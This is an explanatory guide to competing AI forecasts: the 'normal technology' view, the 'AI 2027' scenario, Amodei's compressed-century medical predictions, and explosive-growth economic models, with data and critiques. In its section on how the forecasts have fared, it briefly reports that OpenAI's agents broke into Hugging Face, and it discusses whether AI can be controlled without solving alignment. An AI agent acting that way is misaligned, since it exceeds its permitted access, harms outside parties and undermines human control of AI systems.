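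theahura thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything that people can do, only better. If it will, no jobs remain for humans, and if it won't, some do. But this leaves out time, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor mostly write about. If AI took over most work within six years, tens of millions of people would need new jobs or incomes at once. Over sixty years, most of today's workers would have retired, and governments would have had many chances to correct their mistakes.

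### Common ground with the authors of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks before the essay, describes AI automating AI research in 2027 and soon far surpassing people. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, later wrote a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

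The statement relies on the term "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This means AI that learns, adapts, works alone and cooperates at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that:

- Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology. Industries will hand over tasks gradually, and people who lose one task to AI can probably move to another.
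- If companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the results will not be normal at all.
- By 2027 or 2028, AI may match or beat experts on most of today's benchmarks. In 2029 it may still fail at jobs as simple as booking a flight.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
- Nobody has yet solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend. Current AI should not control critical systems by itself.
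- AI companies should be open about their safety measures, and governments should watch for any company that uses AI to improve AI very rapidly in secret.

Under the second point, strong AGI within a decade would refute the normal-technology view, a kind of test the original essay mostly lacked.

The two sides disagree about how likely that is. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They doubt that a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from real use, at the pace real use allows. The *AI 2027* authors expect AI to automate AI research first, and then progress everywhere else to speed up as a result.

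### How the expectations have fared

Their economic expectations have held up well so far. American productivity growth is still close to its long-run average, four years after ChatGPT. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) accepts this part of their argument, citing average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. But these figures are weak evidence for either camp over the other, because *AI 2027* also forecast that the world of early 2029 would look much as it did in 2025.

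Expectations about what AI can do have fared worse. The joint statement said that, before strong AGI, AI would not be able to work autonomously for long periods. Six months later, in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged "mounting evidence" that agents could work almost alone for very long periods on certain tasks. In the same discussion, they criticised Google for publishing too little about an experiment in which its agents built an operating system for $916. Both camps also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof may not count as independent, but in mathematics the expectation is unlikely to hold until 2029.

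Software has changed quickly too. In April 2025, the two authors thought AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but probably modest. In May 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems (Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). In July, Narayanan told AI researchers that their own field was having to adapt first.

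He also limited the claim in his keynote, saying the framework is correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The guide had already conceded that the authors were more likely to be wrong if this happened. METR has since studied progress at Anthropic, which commissioned the work. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI's help with writing code caused 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, progress without that help would have been 1.2 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast. METR called the estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence from publication. A doubling is far from an intelligence explosion, and faster research doesn't by itself make hospitals or governments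 change faster, but it does make strong AGI within a decade more likely.

The guide claims that controlling AI without first solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Ten months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which undermined that confidence about safety. The failure suggests that control is hard, though it doesn't show that control is impossible.

Slow diffusion also gives little protection against people who misuse AI. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They want governments to strengthen defences across society, while Thompson thinks the danger may justify stopping companies from releasing some models. So someone can accept the forecast of gradual economic change and still expect sudden harm.

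The software industry will probably be the first good test of the economic forecast. Its workers already know how to use AI, computers can check much of what they produce, and little of it needs regulators' approval. If software companies still take decades to reorganise around AI, most other industries will probably take at least as long.

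## Machines of Loving Grace: a century of medical progress in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024) predicts that once AI is powerful enough, biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect medicine to be one of the fields where AI spreads most slowly.

Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI, so he gains if investors and governments believe him. He acknowledges this, and says he usually talks about AI's risks partly because companies that praise its benefits sound like propagandists. He knows some of the subject first-hand from working as a researcher in biology and neuroscience, but calls himself "an informed amateur" on economic development. The essay is a conditional forecast of what could happen if powerful AI arrives and everything then goes right.

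### What powerful AI would achieve

Amodei defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person could do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it can work alone for weeks. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system is an agent rather than a tool. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

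Most of his predictions cover the 5 to 10 years after it arrives:

- Doctors can prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases.
- Cancer deaths and new cases both fall by 95% or more, though some rare cancers persist.
- Embryo screening prevents most genetic disease, and a safer form of gene editing cures most of it in people already alive.
- Doctors can prevent Alzheimer's disease, but may not be able to reverse the damage it has already done.
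- People control their own weight, appearance and reproduction.
- The human lifespan doubles, to about 150 years.
- Most mental illness becomes curable, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction. People who are merely anxious or easily distracted can also get help.
- About half of the health benefits reach even the poorest countries.
- In a "dream scenario", developing economies grow 20% a year.

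Amodei is most confident about medicine, where he thinks more intelligence would clearly help. He is "hopeful, though not confident" about growth in poor countries, because corruption and weak institutions could get in the way. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, since it would also help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that a coalition of democracies get powerful AI first, use it to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. He also imagines fairer courts and better public services, but admits these ideas are vague and perhaps "unrealistically utopian". He finds work and income the hardest subject and treats it briefly, while Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* covers it at book length.

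Some of the medical numbers are imprecise. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling about 2% a year and concludes that human scientists would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that pace, the death rate would fall 87% in a century and take about 150 years to fall 95%. Part of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, which faster research wouldn't repeat.

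### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei asks how much greater intelligence would help with a given task, and what else would hold it back. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains nothing from training more pilots. He rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He lists five limits on how much intelligence can help.

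| Limit | Example | How it might loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells take days to grow, and animal experiments take months | Tests on cells could replace some tests on animals |
| Lack of data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them | AI could speed up the building of a bigger accelerator |
| Complexity | So many reactions interact in the human body that it is hard to isolate the effect of one | New tools could measure or alter one thing at a time |
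| Human constraints | The law requires clinical trials, and people fear some useful technologies | Better science could make trials smaller or less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | They don't loosen |

Intelligence helps least with chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten days.

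Amodei expects these limits to restrict powerful AI severely at first, then less and less as it finds ways around them. AI can't make a mouse age faster, for example, but it might find a blood test that predicts after a month how long the mouse will live. He thinks AI will probably build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the other limits will still slow down science.

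### Fitting a century into a decade

The central argument has five steps:

1. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools for observing living things or altering them precisely, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR.
2. The main thing that limits these discoveries is a shortage of talented, creative researchers.
3. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers can work on them at the same time.
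4. Powerful AI would supply millions of such researchers, so the discoveries would come at least ten times as fast.
5. Most other progress in medicine follows from these discoveries, so it would speed up too.

For the second step, Amodei points out that the same few scientists often make several major discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to use it to edit genes. Many successful projects began as cheap afterthoughts, so money can't have been the main constraint.

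He doesn't expect research to go a hundred times faster, because experiments take time and some have to follow others. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. He thinks that even unlimited intelligence couldn't remove a certain minimum delay, but that a huge amount of work can go on in parallel during it.

The evidence for the second step is weaker than it looks. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets a bigger laboratory, better students and more grants, so a second discovery isn't purely a sign of talent. A lack of data also partly explains the wait for CRISPR. Researchers worked out its purpose in 2005 by searching databases for matches and finding that parts of it matched the DNA of viruses, and those databases were tiny in the 1980s. Amodei's best example of AI solving a hard biological problem is AlphaFold, a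 program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developers trained it on more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent about fifty years working out, and few questions in medicine have comparable data.

The fifth step can be partly wrong without ruining the forecast. If half of all progress became ten times faster and the other half carried on as before, ten years would still bring 55 years' worth of progress. But that assumes the two halves add together. If every new treatment needs both a discovery and a slow step that AI can't shorten, ten years would bring much less.

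### When only discovery gets faster

Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, with five for discovery and laboratory work and seven for clinical trials and approval.

| | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.5 years | 7 years | 7.5 years | 1.6 times |
| Instant discovery | none | 7 years | 7 years | 1.7 times |
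| Discovery ten times faster, one-year trials | 0.5 years | 1 year | 1.5 years | 8 times |

Making discovery ten times faster cuts the total by little more than a third, and going from there to instant discovery saves only another six months. To get anywhere near a tenfold speed-up, the trials have to shrink as well. (Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy.)

Amodei thinks clinical trials can be shorter. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Weak effects do take more patients to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, a simple trial needs roughly 16/*d*² patients in each of two groups, where *d* is the size of the effect divided by the usual variation between patients. A weak drug with *d* = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a strong one with *d* = 0.8 needs about 25. Amodei points to the mRNA vaccines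 for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks a drug that works very well could be approved in about a year.

That is right about the number of patients, but less so about time. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so testing and manufacturing took almost all of the remaining time. The trials gave quick results because they enrolled tens of thousands of people while the virus was spreading widely. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would take much longer, however well the drug worked, because researchers would have to give it to healthy people and then wait for enough of the untreated group to fall ill. Small trials also miss rare harms. A trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000.

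Amodei's answer is better measurement. For example, a reliable marker of ageing could show within months whether a drug slows it. But researchers first have to prove that the marker predicts who will fall ill, which can take years unless old studies stored the right samples. Markers can also be misleading. Several Alzheimer's drugs cleared a protein called amyloid from patients' brains, but the patients kept declining almost as fast.

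A fixed delay matters much less over a long period. If laboratories delivered ten times as many good drugs and each took seven years to test, patients would see no benefit for seven years and then get ten times as many new drugs every year. The delay would take up most of Amodei's decade but only a small part of the time until 2100. This would require hospitals to run ten times as many trials, or companies to get much better at choosing which drugs to test.

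### AI-designed drugs in trials

So far, AI has produced more candidate drugs without clearly making them more likely to work. Andreas Bender and colleagues reviewed the field in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026) and called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", according to *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026). AI has become good at finding molecules that bind to a chosen target in the body, but a drug also has to reach the right tissue without poisoning the patient, and the target has to matter in the disease. Phase II trials usually show whether it does, and AI-designed drugs run into trouble there just as other drugs do. Santoro (2026) adds that finding molecules was never the costly, failure-prone part of making a medicine.

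AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) cites US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates that about 70% of drugs pass Phase I, 33% pass Phase II, and 25% to 30% pass Phase III. At those rates, about 6 drugs in 100 pass all three phases. If AI gave companies ten times as many candidates but they could still test only 100, about 6 would still pass. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (2026), Pearlman compares this to driving a Ferrari in a queue for a single toll booth.

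Picking better candidates would help much more. In an OECD chapter, Szalay reports that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step would halve the cost of a drug project. The same cut would raise the number of drugs that get through in the FDA's figures from about 6 in 100 to about 15, without making any trial shorter. Companies are already trying to do this by simulating trials before they run them, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. They have good reason to, since Novartis lost $30 billion in market value in 2026 when its drug for a rare muscle disease unexpectedly failed a late trial. But trials mostly fail because of biology that people don't yet know, which a simulation can't include.

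By mid-November 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered by AI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but people disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered because its inventors combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is more clearly AI-discovered. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost some. It entered Phase III, the last stage of testing, in July, as McTiernan (2026) reports in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*. Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to find the target and design the molecule, and chose it for development in early 2021. Reaching Phase III took more than five years after that.

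The best late-stage trial news comes from Moderna and Merck, which announced in 2026 that a Phase III trial had met its goals for keeping patients free of cancer. They use AI to choose which features of each patient's tumour to attack, and also give the patient an existing cancer drug. Primack and Rychlewski point out that using AI to help tailor a treatment to each person is different from using it to invent drugs.

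None of this refutes Amodei, because companies designed these drugs years ago with narrow software, and he is predicting what AI will do once it can do nearly every part of a biologist's job. He gives the same reply to biologists who say that AI can analyse data but can't improve it. Derek Lowe, a chemist who writes about the drug industry, doubts that anyone can clean up the existing data on cells enough for AI to learn from it. Amodei would have AI design new experiments and collect better data. That is a reasonable answer, but the experiments would still have to be done in laboratories, where cells take days to grow.

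### Testing in the laboratory, proofs in mathematics

Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey of researchers around the world, in which 58% used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 27% thought they had adequate training, and only 22% of the American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work.

Saving scientists time at their desks also has a limited effect. If AI saved a scientist one day in a five-day week, the same work would go 1.25 times as fast, far short of ten times. And if AI makes ideas easier to produce but no easier to test, testing will become the bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026) called validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders.

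AI may also be steering scientists towards the same subjects. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, find that scientists who use AI have more influence individually, while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. Amodei's third step instead needs researchers spread across many unrelated problems. Someone directing millions of AI researchers could order them to spread out, but they would still make more progress on problems where data already exist.

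Mathematics has none of these delays, and AI has advanced very quickly there. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that models were "beginning to make progress" on unsolved problems. In November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. That same week Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that one important family of calculations has no fast method of a certain kind. That question had been open since the late 1970s, and Aaronson discussed it on his blog. OpenAI also settled how quickly very large tables of numbers can be multiplied, a problem people had worked on for decades, as Andreas Maier reported that month.

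Certifying the Riemann proof was also fast, taking a day compared with one to four years for a Phase III trial. A mistaken proof wastes some computing time, without the harm to people that a mistaken drug can cause. These results strongly support part of Amodei's argument, that enough intelligence can produce discoveries that have eluded experts for generations. They are much weaker evidence about medicine, because they come from mathematics, the one science where his first two limits barely apply.

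Proving unsolved theorems is also the first ability in Amodei's description of powerful AI, so models already meet part of that description. But METR and Epoch AI found that the leading models still design poor tests and misread their own failed experiments. A virtual biologist would need to design good tests and interpret failures correctly, so Amodei's 5 to 10 years have probably not started.

### Living to 150

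Amodei argues that doubling the lifespan is "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. Most of that rise came from saving children, which adds far more years per life than saving old people does. Curing all cancer would raise life expectancy by only about three years, because most survivors would soon die of something else. Amodei's forecast for lifespan could therefore be much too high even if he is right about every disease on his list.

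In the same month as Amodei's essay, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues published *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* in *Nature Aging*. They found that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries has risen more slowly since 1990. They consider radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine learns to slow ageing itself, which is what Amodei is relying on. He mentions drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. Those examples show that biology allows long lives, but not that a drug could give one to a person who is already 60. He also concedes that we might double the human lifespan within the decade without knowing it, since someone who is 75 now would not turn 150 until 2101.

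### Reaching poor countries

Amodei argues that medicines, unlike nuclear power or supersonic flight, generally reach people once they exist. In poor countries this has often taken a long time. A measles vaccine has existed since 1963, yet measles still kills about 100,000 people a year, most of them young children. Effective HIV drugs arrived in 1996, but few Africans received them until foreign donors began paying on a large scale in the early 2000s. The HIV programmes then saved millions of lives, which fits Amodei's view that success depends on a huge effort, but it doesn't make it safe to assume that new treatments will reach poor countries in 5 to 10 years. His more persuasive suggestion is to invent technologies that depend less on health systems, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine or altered mosquitoes that can't spread disease.

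His economic "dream scenario" is much harder to defend. He says that 20% annual growth would raise sub-Saharan Africa's income per person from about $2,000 to China's current level, roughly $13,000, in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, it would reach only about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. The region's population also grows about 2.5% a year, so if the 20% refers to total output, income per person would take nearly twelve years to reach China's level. In his scenario, half of the growth comes from AI advising finance ministers and central banks, on the model of the East Asian economies that grew about 10% a year.

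Development economists had given reasons for doubt well before the essay. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found in 2014 that bursts of very fast growth typically last about nine years and nearly always end in a sharp slowdown, so East Asia is a poor guide to what good advice can achieve. Dani Rodrik has shown that countries now start losing factory jobs at much lower incomes than they used to, which closes off the route East Asia took. Amodei accepts that automation could make this worse and leaves it for economists to solve. Politics is also an obstacle, because many bad policies survive by benefiting the people in charge, who wouldn't change them on the advice of a better economist. Amodei acknowledges corruption but mostly answers that "we have to try".

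### What Amodei changed in 2026

Amodei published a long companion essay about the dangers of AI in January 2026. It is consistent with his earlier medical forecast, but several other things changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, nonetheless calls the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei extends the compressed century from biology to "scientific and economic progress" in general. He also writes that his first essay suggested sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year might be possible. In that essay, published in 2024, the 20% was a dream scenario for developing countries only. He now seems to mean the whole economy, but he gives no new calculation to support this. At those rates the economy would double every four to seven years.

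He has become more worried about who would benefit. In the first essay he hoped that poor countries would start to catch up, but in the second he warns that Silicon Valley could become an economy of its own and leave the rest of the world behind. He now also lists fast progress in biology among the dangers. He writes that longer lives and enhanced minds could still be good, but that trying to make people more intelligent might also make them less stable or hungrier for power.

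Amodei now separates the arrival of powerful AI from its effects on society, some of which may take a few years longer. He still thinks slow adoption will "merely buy us time". In January he said powerful AI was perhaps one or two years away, though possibly much further. If it comes in 2027 or 2028, his forecast period of 5 to 10 years would end between 2032 and 2038. If trials still take as long as they do today, a drug would have to enter them by about 2031 to meet even the 2038 date.

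## Explosive growth: the argument that the economy could double every few years

Other writers had already worked out how AI could make the economy grow even faster than the 10% to 20% a year that Amodei suggested. Tom Davidson was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that wanted to know how soon AI might transform the world, when he wrote *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He asked whether world output could grow more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. At 30%, it would double every 2.6 years. He concluded that such explosive growth was plausible but far from certain.

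### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Davidson starts from thousands of years of economic history, while most long-run forecasts start from the steady growth of the past 150 years. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. Over that history, the steady growth since 1900 looks like the exception. Another tenfold increase would bring growth to 30% a year.

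In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson described the same history as a series of "growth modes". By his estimates, farming economies grew about a hundred times as fast as hunting ones, and industrial economies about a hundred times as fast as farming ones. He took this as weak evidence that a new mode might appear within a century and double output in days.

David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, instead fitted one smooth curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. On this curve, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, which is called hyperbolic growth. Suppose the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, and the first doubling takes 20 years. The second then takes 10 years and the third takes 5, so output becomes infinite within 40 years. Output can't become infinite, but a hyperbolic curve could still describe growth well until something stops it. Roodman's simple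 curve reaches infinity in 2047. In his fuller model, which allows for chance, the median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

Those dates are probably too early. Long-run curves like these typically imply that world output should already be growing about 7% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. When Davidson corrected for this, the predicted date of explosive growth was about 40 years later. The ancient data are also very poor, since nobody measured output in 5000 BCE. Growth may have stayed close to zero until a single jump around the Industrial Revolution, in which case there is no smooth acceleration to extend.

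### Why the acceleration stopped

The usual explanation for the acceleration starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. If one farmer uses a better plough design, every other farmer can use it too. A larger population has more ideas, those ideas help people grow more food, and more food supports a larger population.

The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for this in 1993. He compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE, from Eurasia down to Flinders Island, off Tasmania. Their levels of technology in 1500 CE ranked in the same order as their starting populations. Chance would produce that match once in 120 times. But Eurasia also had more plants and animals worth domesticating, so population may not have been the cause.

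The loop broke around 1880. Families in the richer countries began to have fewer children, the change Kahn's forecast relied on. Extra output then made people richer without increasing the population, so it no longer produced more inventors. Davidson thinks this is why growth levelled off. AI could restart the loop, because people can use extra output to build more AI workers, and those workers could have ideas too.

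### The growth equations

Two equations are enough to show the difference AI would make. The first gives output *Y*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6

Here *K* is capital, *L* is the number of workers and *A* is the level of technology, or TFP. The second gives the growth of technology:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ ÷ *A*^φ

*R* is the amount of research people do, and *c* is a constant. λ measures how much extra research helps, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

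Technology can grow at a steady rate only if *R*^λ and *A*^φ grow equally fast. That means

growth rate of *A* = *r* × growth rate of *R*, where *r* = λ ÷ φ.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate of about 0.32 for *r* in the United States. At that value, research has to grow about 3% a year to keep TFP growing at 1%.

If the number of researchers is fixed, *A* rises while *R* stays the same, and growth fades towards zero. If research grows 4% a year, roughly as it has in the United States since the 1930s, TFP grows 1.3% a year. Capital then grows along with output, which brings growth in income per person to 1.3% ÷ 0.6, or about 2.1%, very close to the American record. But research grew that fast only because a rising share of people became researchers. If research grew 0.5% a year, in line with a slowly growing population, income per person would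 eventually grow less than 0.3% a year. This is why Davidson expects growth to slow if AI doesn't replace human workers.

Now suppose AI and robots can do every job. Firms can build workers as they build machines, so *K* covers both and the first equation becomes

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*d*

If *d* is 1, doubling the machines and AI workers doubles output. This seems reasonable, since a firm could build a second copy of every factory along with its workforce. Research also grows with output, because firms can spend part of their income on AI researchers.

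To find out whether growth can stay steady, suppose output grows at a rate *g* and people always invest the same share of it. Then *K* and *R* both grow at *g*, and *A* grows at *r* × *g*. Putting these back into the equation for output gives

growth of output = *r* × *g* + *d* × *g* = (*r* + *d*) × *g*

This equals *g* only if *r* + *d* is exactly 1. If the sum is below 1, growth fades. If *r* + *d* > 1, growth accelerates, because it funds inputs and ideas that produce even faster growth. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition for acceleration more rigorously.

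With human workers, capital is the only input that firms can build, so *d* is 0.4 and the sum is 0.72. An extra 10% of output pays for machines and research that eventually add another 7.2%, then 5.2%, and so on towards zero. With AI workers, *d* is 1 and the sum is 1.32, so an extra 10% leads to another 13.2%, then 17.4%, and so on. Growth would still accelerate with any *d* above 0.68, so inputs that nobody can build, such as land, could matter quite a lot without preventing this acceleration.

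### How fast the loop would run

Accelerating growth can still be slow. If *d* is 1 and doubling research doubles the rate of discovery, the equations imply that the growth rate rises about 18% each time output doubles. The time growth takes to reach 30% then depends heavily on the starting rate.

| Growth at the start | First doubling | Time until growth reaches 30% | Output by then |
|---|---|---|---|
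| 3% a year | 22 years | 124 years | about 8,000 times |
| 10% a year | 6.7 years | 28 years | about 65 times |
| 20% a year | 3.5 years | 7 years | about 4.5 times |

If full automation left growth at today's 3%, explosive growth would start only after 2150. It could start this century if automation also caused a large initial jump. The size of that jump depends mainly on the cost of an AI worker.

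Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, even without new ideas, growth would exceed 30% if building the equivalent of one human worker cost less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that people save and invest. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on computer prices in 2023 and a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power. At that cost, people would need to save about 20% of output, which is normal in Western countries. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, explosive growth would have been out of reach at 2023 prices, though the price of computing halves roughly every two and a half years.

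Their calculation leaves out the cost of robots, though they mention that an industrial robot for a job such as welding costs about $100,000. Adding one of these robots per worker raises the required saving rate to 83%, which no country could manage. If each robot covers three shifts, the rate falls to about 45%, near the highest East Asian countries have reached. An economy of software alone could therefore grow explosively under much looser conditions than one that also has to build houses and care for the sick.

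### Davidson's odds

In his conclusion, Davidson gives explosive growth this century a probability of more than 10%. He gets this by multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that explosive growth then follows. In the guide to his appendices, he puts the probability at about 30%. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because the first is only a lower limit, but quoting one without the other could mislead readers.

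The first of the two chances has probably risen since 2021, given what AI can now do. Someone who thinks such AI is 80% likely by 2100 and keeps Davidson's one-in-three chance for the second step would get about 27%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the second step, and advances in AI do little to settle it.

Davidson's main doubts also concern the second step. No sector large enough to matter was growing at close to 30% a year. A few essential tasks might resist automation and hold back everything else. Opening new mines, running slow experiments, or waiting for people and laws to adjust could also delay growth. He thought it less than 50% likely that such bottlenecks would keep growth below 30%, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

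### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu, who were then at Epoch AI, went through nine objections and gave each a rough chance of preventing explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | The gains from defying or lifting the restrictions would be enormous |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% | The economy could expand a long way first |
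| Automation is slow | 10–33% | The last tasks to be automated bring the largest gains |
| AI is too unreliable or hard to control | 10–33% | Output could still rise greatly with people doing some of the tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Revisions to GDP show little consistent bias |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | More AI workers would raise output even without new ideas |
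| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% | The preference would have to cover a very large share of spending |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace human labour in general |
| The laws of physics limit growth | 1–10% | The economy is still far from those limits |

Overall, they estimate that if AI can do nearly all human work, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which they define as 33% to 66%. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low.

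The even odds depend on the objections being closely related. If they were independent, and each had the middle probability in its range, the chance that none applied would be only about 24%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections share causes. For example, if large numbers of AIs turn out to be very good at solving problems, they could probably get around several bottlenecks at once. That is a fair reason to put the chance above 24%, but Erdil and Besiroglu don't calculate how far above.

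Slow automation deserves more weight than they give it. They think the transition could take 30 to 40 years at most. In one of their examples, people keep a tenth of all tasks, the tasks are fairly hard to substitute for one another, and output still rises 100-fold. Spread evenly over 40 years, that is 12% a year, which is very fast but well short of explosive. They reply that growth would come mostly at the end, as AI took over the last tasks holding back the rest. That works only if AI eventually takes over those tasks. Their estimate assumes it will, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen for at least the next 50 years.

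Their estimate also isn't fully independent of Davidson's, because Open Philanthropy supported both projects. In 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they now have a financial interest in the idea.

### Energy, materials and regulation

Physical limits probably wouldn't prevent a burst of explosive growth, but they could end one quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight could supply about a thousand times the energy people now use, and that people could build on nearly a hundred times as much land as they do now. If the economy grew 30% a year without using land or energy more efficiently, it would reach the land limit in about 18 years and the energy limit in about 26.

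Heat may set a tighter limit than the supply of energy. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If nuclear power supplied a hundred times today's energy use, the waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. More efficient machines would also help, as would moving industry into space, though building anything large there would take time.

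Explosive growth could outpace the supply of materials. In McKinsey's scenario, copper reserves could keep up with demand because they have doubled every 16 to 20 years, but an economy growing 30% a year doubles in under three years. Miners would have to find and open new deposits about six times as fast as they have so far, or manufacturers would have to use far less copper. AI could help with both, but a new mine often takes more than ten years to open.

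The effect of regulation is harder to estimate. Davidson argues that one country without restrictions would be enough for explosive growth, because its economy would soon be so large that others would have to copy it or fall far behind. Erdil and Besiroglu note that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and that smugglers and emigrants defeated the ban. But Britain was trying to keep a technology from its rivals, whereas a limit on AI would mostly restrict its use at home. Erdil and Besiroglu also compare AI with nuclear weapons, which some countries acquired despite arms control. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons eighty years after the first test, so the comparison is less discouraging for regulators than they suggest.

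### Benjamin Jones's review

Open Philanthropy asked several economists to review Davidson's report. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, called 30% growth "very unlikely". (He is an economist at Northwestern University who has written about AI and growth with Charles Jones.)

He first objected to the comparison with past tenfold increases. The ratio depends on how slowly the ancient economy grew, which nobody knows. If growth was once zero, the ratio is infinite. History does show that growth can rise by about three percentage points, but reaching 30% would require a rise of 27 points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to rule out growth of 3%. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks 30% growth is impossible, but it doesn't show that 30% is likely.

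Benjamin Jones also described what such growth would involve. Incomes that grow 30% a year multiply about 700 times in 25 years, and people would have to replace nearly everything they use several times over. Going from horses to aeroplanes required airports, factories and pilots, and stables fell out of use. The next change would be larger and would happen within a few years, while the owners of old equipment and workers with old skills would try to block it.

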